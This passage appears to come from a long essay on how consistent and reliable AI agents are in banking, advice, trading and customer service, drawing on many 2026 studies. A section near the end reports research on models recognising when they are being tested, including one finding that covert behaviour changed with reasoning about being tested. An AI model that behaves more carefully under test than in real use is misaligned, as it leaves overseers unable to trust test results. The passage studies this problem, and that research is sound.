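The formula sorts the N runs into groups with similar confidence. Group b has n_b runs, an average confidence of c̄_b and a success rate of ȳ_b. The Brier score instead compares each run's confidence c_i with its outcome y_i, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

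Brier = 1 − (1/T) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Suppose an agent handles ten refunds and gets seven right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 70% every time | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.875 | 0.97 |

An agent that always reports 70 percent is perfectly calibrated, but a bank can't use its reports to identify which three refunds to check. The bank can identify them from the reports of the agent in the last row, so that agent has a better Brier score.

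Brier scores in customer service improved from 0.380 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.695 for GPT-5.2 and 0.844 for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 scored only slightly more than the 0.837 that a program would have scored by always reporting the model's average success rate of 79.5 percent. GPT-5.2 scored less than the 0.761 that the same method would have given for its own average. GPT-5.5's confidence did contain some information, since when a successful run was paired with a failed one, confidence was higher for the successful run in 72 percent of pairs. A bank that used it to select cases for review would do better than chance but would still miss many failures.

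### Wrong charges and refunds

The safety measure used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for violations of the airline's rules, such as changing a booking without permission or failing to verify the customer's identity. GPT-4o flagged violations in 64 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's customer-service runs and 6 percent of GPT-5.5's. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violations across the models.

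Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's figures are consistent with five violations with an average weight of 0.6. A medium violation counts 0.5 and a severe one 1, so at least one must have been severe. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. They also acknowledge that a model used as a judge can be unreliable. A bank can avoid that problem for refunds by using ordinary software to compare the amount with the price the customer paid and block the payment if it is too high.

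### How much has reliability improved?

The overall score averages the three dimensions other than safety. On the general-assistant questions, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.85 across the 15 models, while their success rates ranged from 13 to 79 percent. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of progress brought only small gains in reliability, with somewhat larger gains in customer service.

The contrast is partly due to how the score is built. Robustness makes up a third of the total and was already close to its maximum for most models, so the total had little room to rise. A gain of 0.16 on one scale also can't be compared directly with a gain of 66 percentage points on another. The nearly unchanged outcome consistency of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is better evidence for the paper's conclusion, though it concerns only two models from one company.

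One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect models, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep designing harder ones. Two models can also have the same success rate even though one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails on different tasks each time.

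The objection is stronger for routine work. If an agent's average success rate is a, then for two runs on the same task, one can succeed and the other fail at most 2a(1 − a) of the time. This limit is 32 percent at a success rate of 80 percent and 2 percent at 99 percent. An agent that almost never fails at reading income from tax returns therefore needs no separate test of outcome consistency for that job. The argument doesn't apply to close loan decisions, where no answer is clearly correct and success is undefined.

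The other objection is that more consistency isn't always better. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time isn't very useful, and an agent that can vary its approach may get around obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or leave out measures that don't suit their purpose. That is reasonable, but it means a single overall score is a poor guide to whether an agent suits a particular job.

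### A decision based on a summary

Firms often have one model summarize a long document and another make a decision from the summary, which is cheaper than giving the second model the full text. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects investment decisions. They used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts from large American companies in the S&P 100 index during fiscal 2025.

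Two inexpensive models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, used each text to estimate the probabilities that the share's return over the next quarter would be below −5 percent (bearish), above 5 percent (bullish) or in between (neutral). Lee and colleagues averaged three runs and took the most probable label as the decision. These labels resemble sell, buy and hold recommendations, but the researchers asked the models only what the document implied and told them to ignore the share's price.

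When the models read the same full text twice, random variation changed the label in about 10 percent of cases. Averaging three runs lowered the rate to 7.0 percent for filings and 5.7 percent for calls. GPT-5.4-mini then condensed each document to 20 bullet points, about 4 percent of its length, and the decision models received only this summary. The table shows how often their decisions differed from those based on the full text.

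| What the decision model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| One of two such summaries, chosen by an agent that checked the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

An investor who follows 100 companies would thus get a different decision on about 31 of them by relying on plain summaries of their filings. Rereading alone would account for about seven. The summaries account for the rest, but not all of it comes from losing information that any summary would lose. Lee and colleagues used only one summary of each document, so part of the difference may be due to chance in which 20 points the model picked. Summaries by different models led to different decisions on about one document in four.

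The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop the facts needed to interpret them. Facts that supply context, such as caveats and comparisons with the previous year, made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but only 9 percent of those in the summaries. In one example, Lockheed Martin's management said it could not yet quantify its opportunity in the Golden Dome missile-defence project. One summary listed the project among the main sources of growth without this warning, and Gemini's decision changed from neutral to bullish.

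Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by adding omitted facts back to the summaries that had changed a decision. For filings, this brought back the original decision in 37 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 percent when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts. For earnings calls the gap was narrower, 33 percent against 19 to 27 percent. Lost context therefore explains some of the changes, but most decisions stayed changed even with the omitted facts restored.

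The same thing could happen to the electrician. A summary listing "one late payment in five years" is accurate, but if it omits the hospital stay that caused the late payment, the model deciding on the loan will judge the applicant more harshly than the full file warrants. Repeating the decision would not reveal the problem, because every run would use the same incomplete summary. A bank can detect it by deciding a random sample of cases from the full files and comparing the results with the original decisions.

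The simplest remedy was to ask the summarizing model to keep caveats and comparisons. This cut the rate of changed decisions for filings by about ten percentage points and cost less than half a cent more per document. For earnings calls, the effect was small enough to be due to chance. Having an agent check two summaries against the source was not significantly better than this simpler method. Even with the best results, decisions changed almost three times as often as they did from rereading.

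A changed decision can be better or worse than the original. Lee and colleagues compared share returns predicted in a commercial forecasting product with actual returns, using a measure based on how well the predicted ranking of shares matched the real one. Forecasts from plain summaries were about 13 percent less accurate than forecasts from the full documents, while forecasts from summaries that an agent had checked were 8.3 percent more accurate. Lee and colleagues report no margin of error, but the result suggests that a good summary can help a model by removing distractions.

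### Running a business for months

An agent that runs a business changes the situation it will face the next day, whereas each document in the experiment with summaries was a separate case. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark from October, puts an agent in charge of 20 simulated vending machines in places such as offices, campuses and apartment buildings, compared with only one machine in the earlier Vending-Bench. The agent pays for stock when it orders, waits three days for delivery, and must send someone to refill each machine. Products expire 30 or 90 days after they reach the warehouse.

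These rules let an early decision affect the business for weeks. If the agent orders 1,000 units too many of a product that expires in 30 days, it pays for them at once, spends 30 yuan a day on storage, and has less money for products that sell better. Each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, so refilling all 20 machines daily costs 700 yuan a day, while refilling them every fifth day costs an average of 140. Two runs that settle into these two routines in the first week will differ by 560 yuan a day in visiting costs from then on.

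How far repeated runs of an agent drift apart depends on how long the differences between them last. Suppose an agent's daily profit averages 500 yuan, with a standard deviation of 100 yuan between runs. If the differences are independent from day to day, they mostly cancel out. After 100 days, total profit averages 50,000 yuan with a standard deviation of 1,000 yuan (100 × √100), or 2 percent. If each run keeps the same difference throughout because of a pattern of behavior set at the start, the standard deviation is 10,000 yuan, or 20 percent. A one-day test can't distinguish these cases.

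Luck also affects profits. In *AutoVend*, demand varies randomly, and an unusually good or bad day tends to be followed by similar ones. Two runs can therefore end with very different profits even if the agent follows the same policy. A tester can find out how much variation comes from the agent by repeating the simulation with the same random changes in demand each time. Repeating it with new changes shows how well the agent performs under different conditions. A firm can also test a trading agent by running it several times on one stretch of past prices, as long as its trades would have been too small to move the market.

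Long runs in machine-learning research suggest that some kinds of improvement are easier to repeat than others. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 improve machine-learning models for scientific problems, with four independent runs on each of six benchmarks. Gains from ordinary engineering, such as switching to a stronger base model, reappeared in every run, while gains that depended on a new insight varied more. The study focuses on the best run for each problem, which makes sense in research because a scientist can keep the best of four models. An investor gets only one result from running a portfolio for a year, so a fund that tests a trading agent needs to see the worst runs as well.

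## When different answers are right and identical ones do harm

A bank could remove every source of variation described so far and still give the electrician different investment advice on different days. Advice depends on what the client says, and clients often answer the same question differently. The advice should change if the client's wishes have changed, but probably not if the client was only in a different mood.

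### Clients who change their answers

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how much a changed survey answer affects a model's advice. They used a survey in which the US Federal Reserve asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from substantial risk to none. Among households where the same person answered both times, 41 percent gave a different answer in 2009. The financial crisis came between the interviews, but the average answer barely changed, so a general shift towards caution can't explain the changes.

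In October 2026, the researchers described 800 of these households to seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and asked what percentage of their savings should be in stocks. They described each household once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, keeping age, income, education and wealth the same. When the household's answer changed, the recommended stock share moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers submitted the same prompt twice, the share moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. If the electrician has 40,000 dollars in savings, changing one answer would move an average of 9,600 to 14,000 dollars into or out of stocks.

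The models were highly repeatable, so a bank that tested them on invented clients with fixed answers would have found nothing wrong. Advice moved most for young people, by an average of 20 points for clients under 40 compared with 10 points for those aged 60 and over. These averages include households whose answer stayed the same. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also reacted more strongly to those changes.

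### How much weight one answer deserves

Willingness to take risk is payoff-relevant, so advice should respond to it. But a single answer is only a rough measure of it. The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from lasting differences between them. The rest is noise. If the noise is independent each time, reliability equals the correlation between two rounds of answers from the same people. A formula from Truman Kelley's 1927 book on educational measurement uses it to estimate the true attitude:

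estimate = m + ρ(x − m)

Here x is the client's answer, m is the average answer and ρ is the reliability. The 109 people whom Frey and colleagues retested after six months also rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10. Their two ratings correlated at 0.54, much lower than the correlation for the general factor, which combines many measures. With 0.54 as ρ and an average answer of 5, a client who answers 9 gets an estimate of 5 + 0.54 × (9 − 5) = 7.16. If the same client answers 5 next time, the estimate is 5, so a four-point change in the answer changes the estimate by 2.16 points.

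The formula pulls extreme answers towards the average because they are more likely to contain a large error. When few people have a true attitude of 9, many who answer 9 are less bold people who answered too high that day.

An adviser who knows other facts about the client can make a better estimate by starting from the typical answer of similar people. In the American survey, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth predicted 21 percent of the variation in answers. The client's own answer should therefore have a weight of (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33, so a one-level change in that answer should move the estimate by a third of a level.

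To find out whether the models discount answers in this way, Bakshi and colleagues added a note saying answers to the question were very reliable. Without the note, five of the seven models responded about as strongly as with it, and the two Claude models somewhat less strongly. If the note brings out a model's full response to a client's attitude, the advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it would with proper discounting. That assumption is hard to check, and some clients may really have changed their minds between 2007 and 2009. If the true reliability were 0.8, the advice of six models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as it should, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's would move by about the right amount.

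### Asking the client

Bakshi and colleagues also tested two remedies on 200 of the households. Each client's new answer was one level away from their previous one. The first remedy was a note warning the model that such answers are unreliable. The second was a question that asked the client whether they had deliberately changed their mind or misunderstood. The researchers wrote two versions of the client's reply, one saying the new answer was a mistake and the other saying the change was deliberate. The table shows how far the recommended stock share moved, in percentage points, averaged over the seven models.

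| What the model received | After a mistaken answer | After a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer alone | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| The new answer and a warning note | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| The client's reply to the question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The note roughly halved the model's response to both mistakes and deliberate changes, because it contained nothing to tell them apart. The question nearly eliminated the effect of mistakes and kept the full response to deliberate changes. This result is a best case, since real clients may give vague replies or defend a hasty answer.

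The warning note also had the side effect of raising the average recommended share in stocks from 4 to 22 percent for clients who had said they would take no financial risk. Bakshi and colleagues argue that this raises a question of autonomy. Age and wealth affect how much risk a client can afford, but it is for the client to say how much risk they are willing to take. If the client's caution is real, the adviser has overridden it.

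Kelley's formula has the same problem. It reduces the average error over all clients, but it always gives an estimate of 7.16 for a client whose true attitude is 9 and who says so every time. Asking the client a question, or averaging the answers to several, makes advice steadier by providing more information about the client. By a standard formula, three questions with a reliability of 0.47 each would have a combined reliability of 0.73, though Bakshi and colleagues did not test this.

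### Different chatbots, different advice

Clients can also get different advice because they use different chatbots. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), from the University of Georgia, describes a study that put the same household finance questions to seven chatbots. One question was about a 30-year-old with a spouse, two children and an income of 100,000 dollars. The recommended emergency savings ranged from 19,500 to 37,500 dollars (Quartz, 2026). The researchers used the free versions available in August 2025, so current products may differ.

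Both figures could be sensible. If the family spends 6,250 dollars a month, the figures cover about three and six months of expenses, and a common rule of thumb is three to six months. For retirement, most of the chatbots recommended withdrawing 4 percent of savings a year, the traditional advice.

Other differences in the study are harder to defend. DeepSeek recommended 75 percent in bonds for a household led by an African American man and 30 percent for otherwise identical households led by a white man or woman. If this gap is larger than the variation between answers to identical prompts, it is a failure of invariance within one chatbot and a fault regardless of what other chatbots recommend.

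*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) separates disagreement between models from variation within each one. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose among three portfolios for 1,000 invented clients, five times per client. Each model made the same choice all five times for 83 to 92 percent of clients. But the most common choice was the same across all three models for only 72.9 percent of clients.

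Most of the disagreement came from Claude, which chose a bolder portfolio than GPT 5.5 for 253 clients and a more cautious one for three. Claude also tended to recommend more stocks for a child's education than for retirement, while the other two models recommended fewer. Repeating the question or taking a majority vote of one model's answers wouldn't remove such differences. If a bank switched from GPT 5.5 to Claude Opus 4.7, its advice would change for about a quarter of these clients, even though both models give highly repeatable answers. But the disagreement also benefits clients, because a second opinion is useful only if it can differ from the first.

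### Steady because it does nothing

Consistent results can also hide a failure at the task. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models trade cryptocurrencies on historical prices, then repeated the test with three kinds of distortion, including random noise and false signals aimed at common trading rules. They scored each agent from 0 to 100 based on its returns, risk and share of winning trades.

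Eight of the 13 models scored about 33 in all four conditions, with a spread of less than two points. (The 13 include Qwen3-32B twice, with and without extended reasoning.) Yuan and colleagues infer that these agents either hardly traded or bought once and held, so the false signals had few decisions to influence. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were nearly as steady but scored between 46 and 49, so an agent can apparently trade actively and still withstand the distortions.

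Gemma 3 27B's score varied most, from 63 on the original prices, the highest of any model, to 34 with random noise. A bank that chose agents for steadiness would have preferred any of the eight models with flat scores, although Gemma scored slightly higher than all of them even with noise. These figures come from a single run per model on six tasks, so luck may account for part of Gemma's drop.

Staying out of a manipulated market can also be the right decision. To tell caution from inactivity, a tester needs to count the trades and include some cases where a competent trader would clearly act.

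### One error in many places

Suppose each of three banks wrongly declines 10 percent of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will decline only 0.1 percent of sound applicants. If they all use the same perfectly repeatable model with the same instructions, all three will decline the same 10 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of a shared model as perfectly correlated, but this is exactly true only if the model is repeatable. If its answers vary, some applicants wrongly declined by one bank could be approved by the next.

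Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this problem in 2021 and called it algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each firm, yet leave society worse off than noisier evaluators who judge independently would.

Using models from different companies may do less to prevent shared errors than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Many leading models are also nearly risk-neutral in simple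 gambles, so banks that use different ones may still take similar risks.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that whether agreement counts as excessive depends on how often the analyst expects independent models to agree, and on which models and questions the analyst includes. Independent models can often make the same mistake because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the three wrong answers to a question attract 70, 20 and 10 percent of mistaken models, two independent models that are both wrong will match 54 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), not far below 60 percent. Whether the cause is a tempting mistake or shared training data matters for explaining the agreement, but it makes no difference to an applicant whom every bank declines.

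Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg (2024), who argue that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and applicants with several offers can choose the job they prefer.

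### Selling together

Traders who share an error can also move prices. *Agentic Trading* (May 2026), a review, describes how similar agents might all sell when a price falls to the level at which they limit their losses, pushing it down further. The review calls this plausible but notes a lack of studies at scale.

Smaller experiments give some idea of the risk. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a simulated market in which models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and a prediction market in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of n forecasters has the same correlation r, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so this result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68.

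Acting alike can also improve a market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), replacing traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one language model brought the price closer to the asset's underlying value. Random traders are a low standard, since they ignore value completely. The two simulations are compatible because traders who act alike can correct a price or distort it, depending on whether the information they share is accurate.

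### A run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a research bulletin of the European Central Bank, tested whether AI investors would rush to take their money out of a fund. Thirty of the fund's 50 investors decide at the same time whether to redeem a share for 1 or stay. To pay those who leave, the fund must sell assets at a loss, so less remains for the others. Under the main settings in *Ex Machina*, the longer working paper, staying pays an average of

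2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures how well the fund's investments are doing and W is the number of investors who redeem. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems and about 0.79 if the other 29 do. Each investor should therefore stay if the others stay, and redeem if they all redeem. Theory allows either outcome when θ is between 0.5 and about 0.77.

Some of the simulated investors were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error and represent a type of program common in algorithmic trading. When the fund's investments could fail completely, these algorithms all learned to redeem, even when the fund was strong and staying paid more on average. An algorithm that has lost money by staying stays less often, so it seldom learns that staying usually pays.

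The language-model investors were 30 separate requests to DeepSeek-R1 with identical prompts and the temperature set to zero. They never redeemed when the fund was strong. In the middle range their decisions split, because some predicted that the others would stay and some predicted that the others would redeem. They were less prone to runs than the learning algorithms, but harder to predict.

Exact repeatability could have made the language models' behaviour more extreme. Anand and colleagues attribute the differences between the 30 answers to small numerical variations during computation. If the fixed kernels described earlier had removed these variations, all 30 requests would have produced the same reasoning and decision, and the fund would have faced either no redemptions or a full run.

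The models' decisions became more alike when each received a different, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. An investor with a low estimate can infer that other investors probably have low estimates too and may redeem, which gives all of them a reason to follow the same rule and redeem below a certain estimate. The experiment tested one language model in a game without repeated rounds, so it is weak evidence about how real funds would fare, but it shows that identical models need not all redeem at once.

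### When the other side can learn the rule

A counterparty can profit from knowing exactly what an agent will do. A seller who knows that a purchasing agent accepts any price up to 1,000 dollars will ask for 1,000. A rival who knows that a bidding agent always offers 500 dollars can win with 501. In some of these situations, choosing at random is the better strategy according to game theory.

Suppose a purchasing agent can check a delivery at a cost of 10 dollars. The supplier gains 50 dollars by leaving goods out, but loses 150 dollars if the agent notices. If the agent checks every fourth delivery, the supplier can safely cheat on the other three. If instead it checks each delivery with probability q, the supplier's expected gain from cheating is

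50(1 − q) − 150q = 50 − 200q

This is negative once q exceeds 25 percent, so randomly checking slightly more than a quarter of deliveries makes cheating unprofitable, at an average cost of just over 2.50 dollars per delivery. The regular schedule costs about the same but leaves three in four deliveries unprotected.

The earlier result, that a mixture of approving and declining can't beat the better of the two, doesn't apply here because it assumes that the payoff from each action is fixed. The supplier responds to the agent's policy, so the payoff from skipping a check depends on how likely the check was.

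Competitors can also gain by differing. Suppose two funds each buy one of two shares, only one of which will rise, and any fund that picks it gets an equal split of a 100 dollar profit. Share A has a 60 percent chance of rising. If both funds buy A, each expects 30 dollars. A fund that buys B while its rival buys A expects 40 dollars. Kim and colleagues cite work by Raghavan (2024) on such games, in which using a different model from competitors, or adding noise to a model's answers, can be better than using the most accurate model.

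How risky it is to be predictable depends on the opponent. Müller and Müller (2026), in *Cattle Trade*, had seven inexpensive language models and three rule-based programs play 242 games of auctions, bluffing and bargaining. The programs used no randomness, yet two of them beat most of the models, which often overbid and adapted poorly to their opponents' situation. A fixed rule was good enough against these players, but it would be riskier against a seller who can try thousands of offers on a copy of the agent that follows it.

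An agent that needs to randomise should make the draw with ordinary software rather than rely on the model's own variation. The model's probabilities can change with the wording of a prompt, and the supplier writes some of the text that the agent reads. If the bank stores the random seed and keeps it secret, the supplier can't predict the draws, but an auditor can reproduce them later.

### What a bank can still demand

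A bank can reasonably demand a stable policy, in which the same relevant facts lead to the same action, or to the same probability of each action, regardless of how the case is worded. The purchasing agent that checks a fixed share of deliveries at random meets this standard. So does an adviser that changes its recommendation after a client confirms a change of mind, because the confirmed wish is a relevant fact. A stable policy is enough for the argument that consistency should come before delegation, because a tester can use it to forecast behaviour even if single actions are random.

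Tests of such a policy have to include pairs of cases in which the decision should change, as Priest's test with customer complaints did. Otherwise, an agent that never trades would pass by always making the same decision.

Even if each bank's model is consistent, many banks can do harm by deciding alike. A bank can check whether its own model treats two identical electricians the same way. But someone has to compare decisions across banks to discover that every bank in a city declines the same electrician, or that the banks' agents would all sell the same fund on the same day.

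## How much inconsistency is tolerable

A bank that requires a model to follow a stable policy must still decide how much deviation from that policy to accept. That depends partly on whether the bank needs consistent decisions or only predictable ones, because a model's decisions can be one without the other.

### Repeatable but erratic, random but predictable

Suppose one model always gives the same decision on an identical file, but a trivial change of wording can reverse that decision. A second model is unaffected by such changes but approves borderline files at random with a probability of 70 percent, which the bank knows from its tests.

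An overseer should usually prefer the random model to the wording-sensitive one. Out of 5,000 borderline files, the random model will approve about 3,500, and with 95 percent probability the total will be between 3,436 and 3,564. The wording-sensitive model's approval rate could jump when a large broker rewrites its application template. The bank could write up every file itself in one fixed format, but the text would still include the applicant's name and employer, which might also affect the decision. An auditor can reproduce any past decision of the wording-sensitive model, and can do the same for the random model if the bank stores its seeds.

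A borderline applicant has a 70 percent chance of approval at a single bank under either model, if the wording-sensitive model approves 70 percent of possible wordings and the applicant can't tell which. If a bank using the wording-sensitive model refuses an application, a second bank using that model would refuse it too. With the random model, 97 percent of borderline applicants who apply to three banks would get at least one approval (1 − 0.3³).

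Applicants who can pay a broker to find phrases that get loans approved may prefer the wording-sensitive model. Most others have reason to prefer the random one, which also lets the bank truthfully explain that a rejected application was borderline and lost a random draw. A bank that objects to deciding loans by lottery can settle borderline cases by a published rule or leave them to its loan officers.

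A model can also be hard to predict because it usefully adapts its risk attitude to the context. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that the more a model adapts in this way, the less a test in one context helps predict its behaviour in another. A bank that wants this flexibility has to run more tests.

### Where a lender's flips fall

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year. Five percent are borderline, and the model approves each of these with a probability of 0.7. For each of the other 95 percent, it gives its usual decision, approve or refuse, with a probability of 0.99. The two-run formula, 2p(1 − p), gives the expected share of applications in each group that would get a different answer on a second run.

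| Files | Number | Flip rate | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 5,000 | 42% | 2,100 |
| Clear | 95,000 | 1.98% | 1,881 |
| All | 100,000 | 3.98% | 3,981 |

The average flip rate of about 4 percent does not describe either group. More than half of the flips come from the borderline files, which are a twentieth of the total, but the flips on clear files are likely to cost more. If a borderline applicant has a 17 percent risk of default, the van loan is worth 130 dollars to the bank (0.83 × 2,000 − 0.17 × 9,000), so refusing 1,500 such applicants costs 195,000 dollars. On the clear files, the model departs from its usual decision 950 times in a single run. If the usual decision is right and each departure costs 900 dollars, as refusing the electrician would, the total is 855,000 dollars.

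The same average could also hide a group that the model treats badly. If the model approved each of 8,000 self-employed applicants with a 50% chance, and its decision on every other applicant never changed, the expected number of flips would be 4,000, almost the same as before. A lender therefore needs flip rates for each kind of applicant and for each range of default risk.

The number of borderline files depends partly on the model. Mikaelson and colleagues recommend measuring whether a model switches sharply or gradually between options. If its approval probability falls from 99 to 1 percent as the default risk rises from 17 to 19 percent, only files in that narrow band will flip often, but many more will if the same fall is spread over risks from 10 to 26 percent.

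The three-run check, which refers a file to an officer unless all three answers agree, would remove most of the expensive flips. It would refer 3,150 borderline files and about 2,820 clear ones, or 6 percent of all files. The chance of three departures in a row on a clear file is one in a million, so almost no flips on clear files would remain.

### What a clean test record can support

To find out whether a model's rate of failure is low enough, a bank has to run it on a sample of cases. A "failure" here can be a flip, a wrong refund or any other event that the bank can recognise. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is

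(1 − r)ⁿ

A bank that sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, because at a rate of 1 percent the chance of seeing no failures would be 4.9 percent. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 runs. When the failure is a flip, each run is a pair of submissions, so 300 runs require 600 submissions. If the bank sees one failure, it needs about 470 runs to support a 1 percent limit.

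Short tests can pass a bad system or reject a good one. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot agents, a skill failed its exam if one of 100 runs ended in a safety abort. A skill with a true abort rate of 1 percent would still pass 37 percent of the time. The study then tested four skills near the pass mark on 300 more layouts. All four completed 96 or 97 percent of their tasks, but their abort rates ranged from almost zero to between 3 and 4 percent. One skill that had failed the exam had probably been unlucky.

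Even with 300 runs, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of finishing without a failure. After a failed test, a developer will be tempted to make a small change and test again. If the change does nothing and the true rate is 1 percent, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is also about 22 percent, far above the 5 percent risk the bank thought it was taking.

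*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. Because a developer can fix known failures, the paper focuses on the chance that the next case will reveal a kind not yet seen. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this chance divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If 2,000 loan files reveal 12 kinds of failure and six of these appear only once, the estimate is 6 / 2,000, or 0.3 percent. Li and colleagues construct an upper limit on this chance that stays valid even if the developer checks it after every case and stops as soon as it is low enough.

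All these limits apply only to cases like those tested. The basic method of Li and colleagues assumes that the developer draws test cases at random from those the system will handle in use. They extend it to samples that differ from real use in a known way, but a bank rarely knows in advance how next year's applicants will differ. The limit is also an average. If the model always fails on a type of applicant that makes up 0.5 percent of the total, a random sample of 300 has a 22 percent chance of including none of them. To support a 1 percent limit for that type, the bank needs about 300 files from applicants of that type.

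The runs must also be independent. Suppose a bank writes ten template files and makes 30 versions of each by changing the names. If failures depend on the template, the bank has effectively tested ten cases, not 300, and finding no failures supports an upper limit of only 26 percent on the failure rate.

Shared causes of failure are especially dangerous when several checks protect one payment. If each of two checks fails 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 payments. If the same misleading phrase causes both to fail, both fail once in 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in its study of agents that might complete a dangerous task over many attempts.

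They also show that a clean test record is much weaker evidence about a persistent attacker than about a single attempt. Suppose an agent fails all ten test attempts at each of four stages, and an evaluator wants to be 97.5 percent confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1 percent. Under their assumptions, the record supports that confidence for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A bank faces a simpler version of this problem if applicants can resubmit freely. If a file that clearly deserves refusal has a 1 percent chance of approval on each try, it has an 18 percent chance of being approved at least once in 20 tries.

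### When a model recognises the test

A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently in tests. Recent models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, a study with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For each of the three companies whose closed models they tested, the newest model did best. Many of the test transcripts were short question-and-answer exercises, so a test that uses real loan files from a bank's archive might be harder to recognise.

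A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open-weight models they examined. Yet on prompts from an honesty test, at least 94 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised the test.

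Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who made similar changes to open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Nayan and colleagues' finding that the ability to recognise a test and the tendency to act on it vary independently. A high recognition score therefore doesn't show that a model's test results are false. Even so, Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being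 tested so often.

A bank could lose much of its test evidence if a model recognises tests and behaves more carefully in them. Suppose the model recognises 240 of 300 test runs. Only the other 60 show how it behaves when it thinks the case is real. If those 60 runs contain no failures, they support an upper limit of about 5 percent on the failure rate, compared with about 1 percent if all 300 runs had counted.

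The bank can reduce this risk by running the model on live applications before its decisions take effect, with the same prompts and tools as in real use. It can then compare approval and failure rates in the tests, in this trial and after launch. If the rates for applications with similar facts differ between these stages, the test results do not carry over to real use, whatever the reason.

### How consistent are professionals?

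People who make economic decisions for a living are far less consistent than their managers believe. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes "noise audits" at two financial firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other put a dollar value on each. The researchers measured the difference between each pair of judgments as a percentage of the pair's average, so judgments of $600 and $1,000 differ by 50 percent.

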